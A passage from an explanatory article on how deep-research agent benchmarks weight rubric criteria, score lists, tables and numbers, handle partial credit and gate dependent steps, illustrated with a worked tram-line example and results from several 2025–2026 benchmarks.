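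Counts can also be used to check existing weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential. They subtracted half the panel size from the number of "essential" votes and divided the result by half the panel size, which gives a ratio that psychologists have used since 1975. Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. They then compared these ratios with the weights in expert-written rubrics for office work and for command-line computing tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged only 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, so in those rubrics the less essential criteria tended to have larger weights.

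The panel consisted of five roles played by a language model, GPT-5.5, such as a paramedic or a cardiologist for a task about emergency heart care. The result shows that the model and the human experts disagreed about importance, but not which of them was right. With only five votes per criterion, some of the negative correlations could also be chance. Another of Aich and colleagues' figures depends less on the exact order of the criteria. On average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted of the criteria that most of the panel called essential and still keep 95% of the score.

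### Points for the steps of an analyst's work

Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024), in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, avoided weighting individual criteria. They took eight tasks from the kind of research and forecasting that their employer, the startup FutureSearch, does for finance and consulting firms. For each task, they listed the workable strategies and the steps each one required.

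One task was to list the Chinese AI laboratories that had trained a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. An agent could find the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, download its dataset and work out the answer. Or it could compile its own list of large models and find an estimate of how many calculations were used to train each one.

A successful step earned 1, a partly successful step earned 1/3, and a step that failed or was never reached earned 0. Half of the score was the average over the steps in the agent's best strategy, and the other half was the mark for the final result, which was also 1, 1/3 or 0. So an agent that completed every step but couldn't combine the findings into an answer got 0.5.

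All the steps in a strategy have equal weight, so each is worth less when there are more of them. In the task about Chinese laboratories, each of the three steps with Epoch's dataset is worth 1/6 of the score, and each of the two steps in the other strategy is worth 1/4. Another task, to find the number of paying ChatGPT users, has 14 steps, each worth less than 4%. Learning that there were three paid tiers earns as much as making a reasonable estimate of how fast subscriptions had grown.

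Reserving half the score for the result limits how much this can distort the total. If the nine entries of the tram table were the steps and the conclusion were the final result, the agent would get half of 6/9, or 0.33, for the steps. A grader who considered the result partly successful, since two thirds of the table is right, would add half of 1/3, for a total of 0.50.

### Importance, effort or difficulty?

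Starace and colleagues specify that their weights reflect importance, not necessarily how hard something is to implement. In the tram rubric, weights based on effort would give the conclusion almost no credit, because it takes only three divisions once an agent has the lengths and costs. If the length of line C appeared only in a scanned planning document, weights based on difficulty would give that fact the most credit, although the reader needs it no more than the other two lengths.

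Weighting criteria by difficulty can help when the aim is to compare agents, since a criterion that every agent meets can't separate them. But it rewards obscure discoveries over what the user asked for. Weighting by importance is better for judging whether a report is useful, though importance depends on the reader. Someone who only wants a list of new lines would be right to prefer the first score of 0.60.

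### Do other weights change the ranking?

On a single task, the choice of weights can easily change which agent scores higher. For example, a second agent might name all three lines and correctly say that C was cheapest, but give only the cost of C and no lengths. With equal weights, it would score 0.50, below the first agent's 0.60. The weights of 1, 2 and 5 would reverse that order, giving the second agent 10/17, or 0.59, and the first agent 0.47.

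Over a whole benchmark, such reversals may cancel out. Perplexity published both a weighted score and an unweighted pass rate for seven systems.

| System | Weighted score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 56.9% |
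| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 48.0% |

The order is the same, even though the weights in *DRACO* vary enormously. The pass rate is higher throughout, probably in part because it gives credit for avoiding faults.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, found the same stability when they changed the weights of whole parts of a score. Half of their score comes from pass-or-fail checks and half from experts' ratings of five qualities. Under four other weightings of these halves, each of the three agents' average scores moved by less than one point and the ranking stayed the same. In the results, OpenAI's o3 comes first with 61.4, followed by Gemini with 52.6 and Claude with 38.5, although one sentence in the paper reverses this order. The test is less severe than it sounds, because an average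 can stay this steady only if an agent does about equally well on both halves or the new weights are close to the old ones.

Weights matter more when the task is to choose between two answers. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a plain answer that correctly names Paris. To measure the effect, they took six sets of paired answers in which the preferred answer was known. They changed the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and counted how often the preferred answer scored higher.

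Their own method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time. The model picks the more important one, then picks again with the order reversed, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. A preferred criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as double. With doubling, if the model prefers the tram conclusion to both a cost and a length, and considers those two equal, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

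If the model also rates the cost above the length, no weights fit exactly, because the conclusion would have to be worth both two and four times the length. The method then finds a compromise in a standard way, by putting the ratios in a matrix and taking its principal eigenvector. Here the weights are about 0.49 for the conclusion, 0.31 for the cost and 0.20 for the length. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with access to its earlier reasons.

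The table compares this method with equal weighting and with two of the seven other methods that Yang and colleagues tested. In one, a model assigns all the weights at once. The other ignores how important each criterion is and gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to be correlated.

| Set of paired answers | Equal | Assigned at once | Less weight for overlap | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
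| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Setting weights by comparing criteria in pairs improved on equal weights on all six sets, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose two of the pairwise method's settings separately for each set, which may slightly inflate these gains. Having a model assign all the weights at once helped by less than one point on four sets and did slightly worse than equal weights on the other two.

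Of the six, ResearchQA is the closest to web research because its questions are scholarly. On its questions, reducing the weight of overlapping criteria produced nearly all of the gain without any judgement of importance. The tram rubric has similar overlap, since four of its ten criteria fail together when an agent misses line C. Even with the best weights, the preferred answer scored higher in only 61% of the ResearchQA pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the errors must come from the criteria, the verdicts or the preferences.

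Comparing criteria in pairs also requires many more questions to the model as rubrics grow. A rubric of ten criteria takes 90 questions, and one of 39, the average length in *DRACO*, takes nearly 1,500, not counting repeats. Trying different weights takes almost no computation by comparison, because the verdicts stay the same. A benchmark that publishes its verdicts therefore lets readers who disagree with its weights apply their own.

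## What does an answer earn for some of the facts?

Every verdict in the tram examples so far has been 1 or 0, but many answers fall between the two. An agent may return two of the three lines, or give a cost that is nearly right. Evaluators mostly score lists and tables with measures from search engine research, which count the correct items. They disagree more about how to score a single criterion that a report partly meets, and some give no credit for partly meeting it.

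### Marking a list

A grader needs the complete list of correct items to mark a list this way. *Precision* is the share of the items given that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct items that the agent gave. The agent's report names lines A and B and no others, so its precision is 2/2, or 1, and its recall is 2/3. *F1* combines the two figures:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

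The report's F1 is 0.80. If the agent had also named two lines that opened years earlier, its recall would still be 2/3, but precision would fall to 2/4 and F1 to 0.57.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that listed 1,000 tram lines, including all three correct ones, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.003. The ordinary average of these is 0.50, while F1 is 0.006.

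F1 doesn't deter every guess, though. Suppose the agent has A and B and is deciding whether to add a third line. A correct guess raises F1 from 0.80 to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.67. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a 40% chance of being right. In general, the break-even chance is half the current F1, so an agent with a poor list has reason to guess more freely than one with a good list.

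*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 as the main measure for 900 questions, many of which ask for a complete list. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. When the agent finds no more countries, it has to judge whether it has missed any or the list is complete. It also has to notice when two names refer to the same thing, because duplicates lower precision.

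Gupta and colleagues also sort each answer into one of four outcomes, which would apply to the tram question like this:

| Outcome | Lines named | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | A, B, C | 1 |
| Correct with extraneous answers | A, B, C and a wrong line | 0.86 |
| Partially correct | A, B | 0.80 |
| Fully incorrect | Two wrong lines | 0 |

They treat the second outcome as hedging, which they count as a failure when a question has only one answer. An agent that gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney" scores 0, although the formula would give it 0.67. By the same rule, an agent that answers "B or C" when asked for the cheapest tram line would score 0.

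The choice between F1 and the share of fully correct answers can change which agent looks better. These are the top four of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested, with all figures in percent:

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
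| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 76.9 |

GPT-5 got more answers exactly right than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though the difference is within the uncertainty of the test. Gemini had the higher F1 because it less often returned nothing correct. About a quarter of the top-row agent's answers were partly right, and their average F1 must have been about 0.66.

### When does padding pay?

Listing an extra item can raise recall but never lower it, so a benchmark that measured only recall would reward agents for listing everything they found. *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares the papers that agents find on a research topic with the papers that experts cited, shows how recall and F1 can diverge. In the main test, the best agent, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 20.9% and an F1 of 24.4%. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest recall rose to 25.1% but the highest F1 fell to 19.7%, because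 the newer agents improved their recall mainly by listing more papers. The comparison is rough, since the later test also described the topics differently.

Some benchmarks use recall alone because precision counts any item the agent gives that isn't in the answer key as wrong. This is fair when an evaluator can list every correct item, such as the tram lines a region opened last year. But if the question is why a line was cheap, an agent might find good evidence that the evaluator missed, and it would be unfair to mark that evidence wrong.

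*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure suited to each task. The benchmark has 89 questions of eight types and comes from FutureSearch, the startup whose step-by-step marking scheme appeared in the previous section. It is unrelated to *DeepResearch Bench II*.

| Type of task | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find a number | Class II recalls of medical devices in the US | 1 or 0 |
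| Derive a number | Account closures that chess.com reported for 2024 | 1 or 0 |
| Find the original source | A claim about clicks on phishing links | 1 or 0 |
| Find datasets | Stock market flotations per year since 1980 | Recall |
| Gather evidence | How hard the problems in a mathematics benchmark are | Recall |
| List what fits a description | Working satellites hit in accidental collisions | F1, or recall alone |
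| Compile a table | US software jobs by year | F1 on rows, or recall alone |
| Judge a claim | A ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to a human estimate |

The first three types earn no partial credit. When a task asks for a number, the agent must give the right figure, quote a passage that supports it, and use a source at least as reliable as the evaluators' own. An agent that does only two of these gets 0. Bosse and colleagues accept this as a limitation and rely on averaging over enough questions to distinguish between agents.

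When the evaluators use recall, they usually limit how many items an agent may return. A question about a company's current projects might allow 15 items and require the three most prominent. The evaluators choose the required items so that any reasonable answer of that length would include them. The limit rules out the answer with 1,000 tram lines, but the agent can still fill the other 12 places with anything. With a limit of 15, a tram report that named A, B and two wrong lines would score 0.67, the same as one that named only A and B.

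For claims, the agent gives a probability that the claim is true, and the score depends on how far this is from the estimate of a human researcher:

score = 1 − |agent − human| ÷ max(human, 1 − human)

If the researcher says 80% and the agent says 50%, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. The divisor is the largest error the agent could have made, so scores run from 0 to 1. An answer of 50% always scores at least 0.5, so an agent could earn at least half marks on all of these questions without doing any research. On a task that asks for a list, an empty answer scores 0. This difference is one good reason for Bosse and colleagues' warning against comparing scores between types of task.

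### Rows and cells

When the answer is a table, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as an item. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 questions whose answers are large tables. For one question, the agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

A program first checks that the agent's answer is a readable table with the right columns, and gives it zero if it isn't. It then matches the agent's rows to the correct ones using a column that identifies each row, in this example the date, and checks each cell using that column's rule. Some columns need an exact match, others accept approximate numbers or dates in different formats, and a model judge handles names that people may write in several ways.

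Wong and colleagues calculate F1 twice, once over whole rows and once over single cells. A row counts as correct only if every cell in it is correct. They also report how often the whole table is entirely correct. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) uses the same three measures and adds an F1 for the identifying column alone, which tests whether the agent found the right items, whatever it reported about them.

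The measures reward different answers. Suppose that the tram table has three columns, for the name, length and cost of each line:

| Answer | Names only | Whole rows | Single cells | Perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, all figures right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All three lines, one wrong cost | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0 |
| All three lines, every cost wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A and B, plus two wrong lines | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

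The first answer scores higher than the second when the items are rows and lower when they are cells. A row with one mistake lowers both precision and recall, while a missing row lowers only recall. An agent that is unsure of line C's cost may therefore score better on the row measure by leaving out line C. Most readers would rather have the row with a doubtful cost, at least if the agent marked it as doubtful, so cells seem the better unit for this table. Rows make more sense when one wrong entry makes the rest of the row useless, as with a list of flights to book.

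The ranking of real agents also depended on whether tables, rows or cells were graded. When Wong and colleagues had several copies of a model work together, OpenAI's o3 produced perfect tables most often, 5.1% of the time against 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude scored slightly higher on rows (38.5% against 37.8%) and clearly higher on cells (62.2% against 57.3%).

People working alone produced a perfect table only 20% of the time, although they scored 82.4% on cells. The size of the tables explains much of this. The correct tables average about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. An agent that got 99.9% of cells right, with errors scattered at random, would produce a perfect table of 1,000 cells only 37% of the time. With tables this large, the share that are perfect hardly helps to tell a careful agent from a careless one.

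*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer as a list of claims, each with supporting sub-claims. For example, one question asks which airliner made an unusually high number of go-arounds before landing, and asks for the time, runway and landing aids for each attempt. Java and colleagues adjust precision and recall so that a claim gets no credit if it is wrong or if all its sub-claims are wrong. They reason that a reader judges a claim partly by its support.

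In the tram example, each line would be a claim, with its length and cost as sub-claims. An agent that named line C but got both figures wrong would earn nothing for that line. If it got one figure right, it would earn some credit. This rule reduces the value of a lucky guess without rejecting a whole claim over one error. OpenAI's research agent did best on the 100 questions, with an average F1 of 0.55.

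### How close does a number have to be?

Few readers would mind if a report put line C's cost at €199 million when the answer key gives €200 million, so most graders accept numbers within some margin. Xie and colleagues, whose tasks are grids of 64 cells, accept amounts of money and ratios within 10% of the reference answer unless a cell has its own rule. For line C, that would allow any cost from €180 million to €220 million, a much looser margin than the €5 million suggested earlier for the tram rubric.

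For percentages, they accept anything within two percentage points. A relative margin would be very strict for small percentages, since 10% of 3% is only 0.3 points. But a two-point margin is generous for the same figure, because it accepts anything from 1% to 5%. The sign must also be right, so they don't accept a small profit when the correct answer is a small loss.

With a 10% margin, two figures can pass while a third calculated from them fails. If a report overstates a line's cost by 10% and understates its length by 10%, both figures pass, but the cost per kilometre is 22% too high and fails. Figures within the margin can also put two lines in the wrong order. The true costs per kilometre are €30 million for line A and €25 million for line B. A report that gave €27.2 million for A and €27.4 million for B would be within 10% on both, but it would rank B as more expensive. If the order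 matters, the rubric needs a separate criterion for it.

Sometimes the right answer is a range, for example because good sources disagree. Xie and colleagues then give full marks if the agent's range covers at least 80% of the reference range and the agent explains how it got there. Covering 30% to 80% earns half marks. A single number counts as a range of zero width, so it earns nothing even if it is in the middle of the reference range.

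This default rule has the same weakness as recall. It measures how much of the reference range the agent covered but doesn't limit what else it included, so a range from 0% to 100% would completely cover any reference percentage. Some cells have stricter rules that prevent this. For example, one cell is for the share of the carmaker BYD's operating profit that is exposed to European tariffs, and its reference range is 6% to 9%. Its rule allows two percentage points around the central estimate and requires the agent to mention the tariff rate.

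For other cells, the right answer is that nobody has published the figure. One such cell is for the profit margin on a Qualcomm chip, which the company doesn't report separately. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available, explained why, and got full marks. DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated 40% to 55%, described its method, and got half marks. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3%, citing a blog post, and got no marks. Scoring the exact number below the range is reasonable because the number's precision was false.

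### Half marks for one criterion

Suppose a rubric for a report on new tram lines has the criterion "gives the cost of each new line", and the agent's report gives two of the three costs. Sharma and colleagues let the judge choose "partially satisfied" in such cases, which counts as 0.5 in their scoring formula. Penalties work the same way, so a report that partly commits a fault loses half the penalty's points.

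Xie and colleagues use four levels, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A partly correct answer gets 0.5, such as one with the right direction of change but a value outside the margin. "A marginally relevant attempt" gets 0.25. But their default rules for precise values, ranges and unavailable figures never use 0.25, so it isn't clear from those rules how it differs from 0 or 0.5. The rule for 0.5 is also lenient if taken literally. Any cost is a positive number, so a report that put the cost of line C at €2 billion would have the right sign and could get half the credit.

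A question about BYD's gross profit per vehicle illustrates the value of half marks. GPT-5.5 found the right profit margin and number of vehicles, but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue instead of its car business's revenue. It got 0.5, while two models that used the right revenue got 1. Half marks seem fair for a sound method with one wrong input.

The published figures don't fit this account, though. The car business had revenue of 602 billion yuan, a margin of 20.2% and deliveries of 4.27 million, which gives about 28,500 yuan per vehicle. The reference answer is 38,200, with an accepted interval of 35,000 to 42,000, so the right method would fail with these inputs. GPT-5.5's mistaken method, which uses revenue of 777 billion, gives about 36,800 and would pass. The paper may misstate one of the inputs, but the example also shows that a carefully graded scale helps little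 if the reference answer is wrong.

More generally, half marks can reward vagueness. A second tram report might name all three lines but state only that each is under 15 kilometres long and cost under €400 million, without identifying the cheapest. Under the rubric with ten equal criteria, it gets three points for the names. If the judge considers every length and cost partly met, it gets another three, and its total of 6 out of 10 ties with the first report, which has four exact figures. If the judge could only mark each criterion as met or unmet, the vague report would score 3.

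An average that includes half marks is also harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's score of 33.37% on the benchmark of Xie and colleagues could mean that it got a third of the cells right or two thirds half right. Reporting the share of cells at each level would show which is closer to the truth.

### Do people and judges agree on "partly met"?

The main objection to half marks is that graders disagree about when to give them. Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine human experts on 303 reports, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as not met. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell agents apart.

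Some of the drop from two verdicts to three is expected even if the judge stays just as far above chance, because the chance level is lower with three verdicts. A judge that ignored the reports and gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as people do, would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three.

The table estimates the size of that fall. For example, on reports by Google's Gemini agent, the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.760 with two verdicts, which is 52% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With three verdicts, chance is 0.33, so the judge would score 0.68 if it again got 52% of the way from chance to 1. The other rows use figures from Huang and colleagues, who compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts.

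| Benchmark and judge | Two verdicts | Three verdicts, expected | Three verdicts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | 0.68 | 0.567 |
| Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.86 | 0.806 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.79 | 0.718 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.82 | 0.630 |

In the first row, the lower chance level accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.19 drop. The remaining 0.11 is a real loss of agreement. Every judge in the table shows some real loss, but the size varies a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with people more often than Qwen 3.8 Max did when there were two verdicts, but much less often when there were three. A benchmark that allows half marks should therefore test its judge with half marks.

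The criteria matter at least as much as the number of verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with three verdicts on Huang and colleagues' criteria than with two on Sharma and colleagues' criteria, which are more varied. Huang and colleagues' criteria all ask about a relationship between two subjects.

In both studies, the judges chose among three verdicts, and the researchers merged two of them afterwards. Merging can't turn an agreement into a disagreement, so it could only raise the number of matching verdicts or leave it unchanged. Neither comparison shows how a judge would behave if "met" and "not met" were its only choices. It might count some borderline cases as met, and its scores would then differ from the merged ones.

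Macro F1 also doesn't measure how much each disagreement affects the score. Suppose an expert considers a one-point criterion partly met. If the judge's verdict is "met", the score is off by half a point with three verdicts but by a whole point with two, because the expert's "partly met" becomes "not met". If the judge's verdict is "not met", the score is off by half a point with three verdicts and by nothing with two. Using two verdicts increases agreement, but the scores could be closer to the experts' or further from them, depending on which disagreement is more common.

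Huang and colleagues count a partly covered relationship as uncovered, although their judge still gives three verdicts. They merged the two verdicts because all three judges agreed more with people that way. This suits their criteria fairly well, since a report that mentions two subjects without connecting them has missed the relationship being graded.

For the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, the choice made no difference to the ranking:

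| Agent | With half marks | Without half marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.067 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.079 |

Each difference is half the weight of the partly met criteria, so these criteria account for roughly 12% to 16% of the available points, ignoring penalties. The gaps between the agents are slightly wider without half marks, which supports the claim that half marks don't help to separate them. This is a weak test, though, because both columns come from the same verdicts, Perplexity is far behind in each, and only Gemini and OpenAI were close enough to swap places.

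### Splitting the criterion instead

A rubric writer can often avoid having to decide what a partial answer earns by splitting the criterion. "Gives the length and cost of line C", worth two points, can become one criterion for the length and one for the cost, worth a point each. A report with only the cost then gets one point out of two, the same as with a half mark. The two verdicts also show which figure is missing, and a mistaken verdict changes the score by one point instead of possibly two.

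Judges can be very reliable when each part is a single fact. Wong and colleagues compared their automatic marking of cells with human marking on 200 answers, and the two agreed about 98% of the time with each of the four model judges they tried. The figure is high partly because they had revised any question on which the automatic and human scores were less than 95% similar. Simple agreement also looks higher than macro F1 because it doesn't adjust for some verdicts being much more common than others. The result is still strong evidence that judges rarely mark a well-defined cell wrongly.

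Some criteria are harder to split into separate facts. Suppose a report should explain that line C was cheap because it reused an old railway. If the rubric writer splits this into "says that line C was cheap" and "says that line C reused an old railway", a report can earn both points without connecting the two facts. One verdict on the whole explanation is better here, and half a mark may be fairest for a report that mentions the railway but doesn't say how it reduced the cost.

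The rubric should then say in advance what earns the half mark. Xie and colleagues do this for numbers, with margins and required explanations. Two people marked 200 cells, and the scores they agreed on matched the model judge's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.90 for precise values and unavailable figures, and most disagreements were about ranges near the edge of a margin. So four levels can work, at least when they are tied to numbers. For the explanation about line C, a written rule might read: "Full marks if the report says that reusing the old railway saved money, half if it mentions the railway without linking it to the cost, and otherwise nothing."

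## What if one step depends on another?

The scoring rules so far add up points for separate facts, so a report can make up for missing one fact by supplying others. This works well for a list of tram lines, where the entry for line A is useful even if the entry for line B is wrong. It works less well when some facts are essential, or when one fact matters only if another is correct.

Suppose a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Five suitable pieces that cost twice the budget would meet most of a plain checklist's criteria, but the user can't buy them. Or suppose a user wants the email address of a certain paper's first author. An agent that picks the wrong paper may still find the correct address for that paper's first author, which is useless. Giving the essential criterion more weight only reduces the problem, because a report can miss a criterion that Sharma and colleagues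 call mandatory and still score above 90%.

### Gates

The rubrics of *Mind2Web 2* deal with both cases. Each is a tree, as in *PaperBench*, with an average of 34 leaves that score 0 or 1. Every point below the top, called a node, is either critical or non-critical. A critical node is a gate. If it fails, the node above it scores 0, however good everything else is. Non-critical nodes earn partial credit. The score of a node with others below it is:

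- 0, if any critical node directly below it scores less than 1
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical nodes directly below it
- 1, if all the nodes directly below it are critical and all of them score 1

The judge applies these rules from the leaves up to the top. In a furniture task like the one above, each piece is a non-critical node, and its requirements are critical nodes below it. If only the wardrobe fails a requirement, it scores 0 and the whole answer scores 4/5, or 0.80. The budget is a critical node, so a list that goes over it scores 0.

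A tree for the tram question could have four non-critical nodes at the top, one for each line and one for the conclusion. Each line has three critical nodes below it, for its name, length and cost. The agent's report gets 1 for line A, 1 for line B, 0 for line C and 0 for the conclusion, an average of 0.50. If the report gave the wrong cost for line A, that line would score 0 and the total would drop to 0.25. On the plain list of ten criteria, the same mistake would lower the score only from 0.60 to 0.50.

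A stricter rubric writer could make the conclusion critical, since the user asked which line was cheapest:

| Answer | Plain count | Gated, conclusion non-critical | Gated, conclusion critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same report with line A's cost wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Line C" and nothing else | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everything right except line B's length | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
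| All three lines right, but no conclusion | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

When the conclusion is critical, a lucky guess earns nothing, because a critical node beside non-critical ones adds no points of its own and only determines whether theirs count. This is also why the fourth answer falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though its conclusion is right. A gate can be harsh, as the last row shows. That report gives all the lengths and costs, so a reader needs only three divisions to find the cheapest line, but it scores zero.

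A critical node must score exactly 1 to pass, so one placed near the top of a tree can turn a small fault into a total failure. If the whole table of tram lines were one critical node, a single wrong length would reduce the report to 0. Gou and colleagues also make it critical that a cited page supports the claim, wherever a citation is reasonable to expect. A tram line with three correct facts would therefore score 0 if the page cited for its cost gave a different figure.

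For cases like the email address, a rubric writer can mark a node as sequential. The judge then checks the nodes below it in order and stops at the first failure, so an agent that finds the wrong paper also gets no credit for the address. Stopping early also avoids pointless checks.

A rubric should check items in sequence only when the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a rubric makes the name, length and cost of line A non-critical and checks them in that order. A report with the right name, a wrong length and the right cost would earn only 1/3, because the judge would stop at the length. Without the sequence it would earn 2/3, which is fairer, because a wrong length doesn't make the cost wrong. Only the name has to come first, because a correct length and cost are no help if they belong to a different line.

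### When is part of an answer useful?

Gou and colleagues allow partial credit only when a partial result is real progress and has practical value for the user. They reason that an item that meets only some of the requirements is usually no use. A wardrobe with the right colour and price won't help someone if it is too wide for the room, so it gets no partial credit. A list in which four of the five pieces of furniture are suitable is still useful, so it gets partial credit.

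The rule is harder to apply when the reader can finish the work. Suppose that in the tram report, the agent gives line A's name and length but says it couldn't find the cost. A reader who knows where the region publishes its accounts could look up the missing figure in a few minutes, and the agent would have saved them most of the effort. Yet line A scores 0 if all three facts are critical.

If the report instead gives a wrong cost without any warning, the reader doesn't know anything needs fixing. To find the mistake, they would have to check every figure in the table, which is much of the work they wanted to avoid. A score of 0 for line A is easier to defend in this case, but the gate also gives a 0 when the report admits the gap.

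If the reader can fill gaps, a rubric might make only the name critical. Line A would then score 0.50 with its cost missing, and the whole report would score 0.38 instead of 0.25. The scoring formula has no penalties, so a wrong cost would still score the same as a missing one unless the rubric checked separately for wrong costs.

Where to allow partial credit is partly a matter of taste. A reviewer who hadn't worked on the marking programs checked 15 of the rubrics for Gou and colleagues. The reviewer agreed with all 15 but suggested a different level of strictness for partial credit in two. In one, the reviewer would have removed partial credit from a node but accepted that the existing rule was reasonable.

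### Reducing credit instead of removing it

A scoring rule can also reduce the credit for a later fact when an earlier one is missing. Huang and colleagues do this in *DRBench Pro*, where each criterion is a link in a tree of Wikipedia articles. Each task covers ten branches of the tree, up to three links deep.

An invented chain about the trams shows how the rule works:

1. The region opened line C.
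2. Line C reuses an old railway.
3. The railway was built to serve a mine.

A report might describe the railway and its mine without mentioning that line C runs on the same route. The third fact is still true, but the reader can't see what it has to do with trams.

Huang and colleagues calculate two scores, starting from the ends of the branches. At the last link in a chain, both scores are simply 1 or 0. For every earlier link, they use these formulas, where x is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't:

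breadth = 0.6x + 0.4b

depth = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

Here b is the average breadth of the links directly below, and d is a weighted average of their depths, with weights of 1 for the best, 1/2 for the next, 1/4 for the one after that, and so on. When the report misses a link, it loses the 0.25 for that link. The last bracket in the depth formula is also 0.75 instead of 1, so the report keeps three quarters of the credit it would have had for the links below the missed one.

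The table applies both formulas to the tram chain and combines the results using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The last column shows what a sequential node would give.

| Facts in the report | Breadth | Depth | Combined | Checked in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| First and third | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
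| Second and third | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0 |

A plain count would give 0.67 to each of the last three reports. Huang and colleagues say that depth rewards continuity, and filling a gap does always raise the score. But a report that skips the middle fact scores higher, both on depth and overall, than one that covers the first two and stops. The formula evidently gives more credit for reaching the end of a chain than for covering it without a break.

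This rule is reasonable for links between Wikipedia articles, because a report can say something true and interesting about the mine without mentioning the link in between. It would be a poor rule for finding the email address, because once the agent has picked the wrong paper, nothing it finds afterwards has any value.

For the whole task, breadth is the plain average over the ten branches, while depth again gives the best branch the most weight, half of the total. An agent that covered one branch completely and ignored the other nine would score 0.10 on breadth and 0.50 on depth. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.22, lower than their ordinary average of 0.30, because a geometric mean, like F1, stays closer to the weaker score.

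The tree also stops remote details from dominating the score. About 80% of the criteria are three links from the starting article. In a full tree of 310 criteria, each of these is worth about 0.06% of breadth, compared with 6% for a link at the start of a branch. If all criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 0.3%.

Applying the formulas to the tram question, with each line's name above its length and cost and the conclusion as a fourth branch, gives the agent's report a score of 0.63. A wrong cost for line A lowers the score to 0.57, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.50 to 0.25 with gates.

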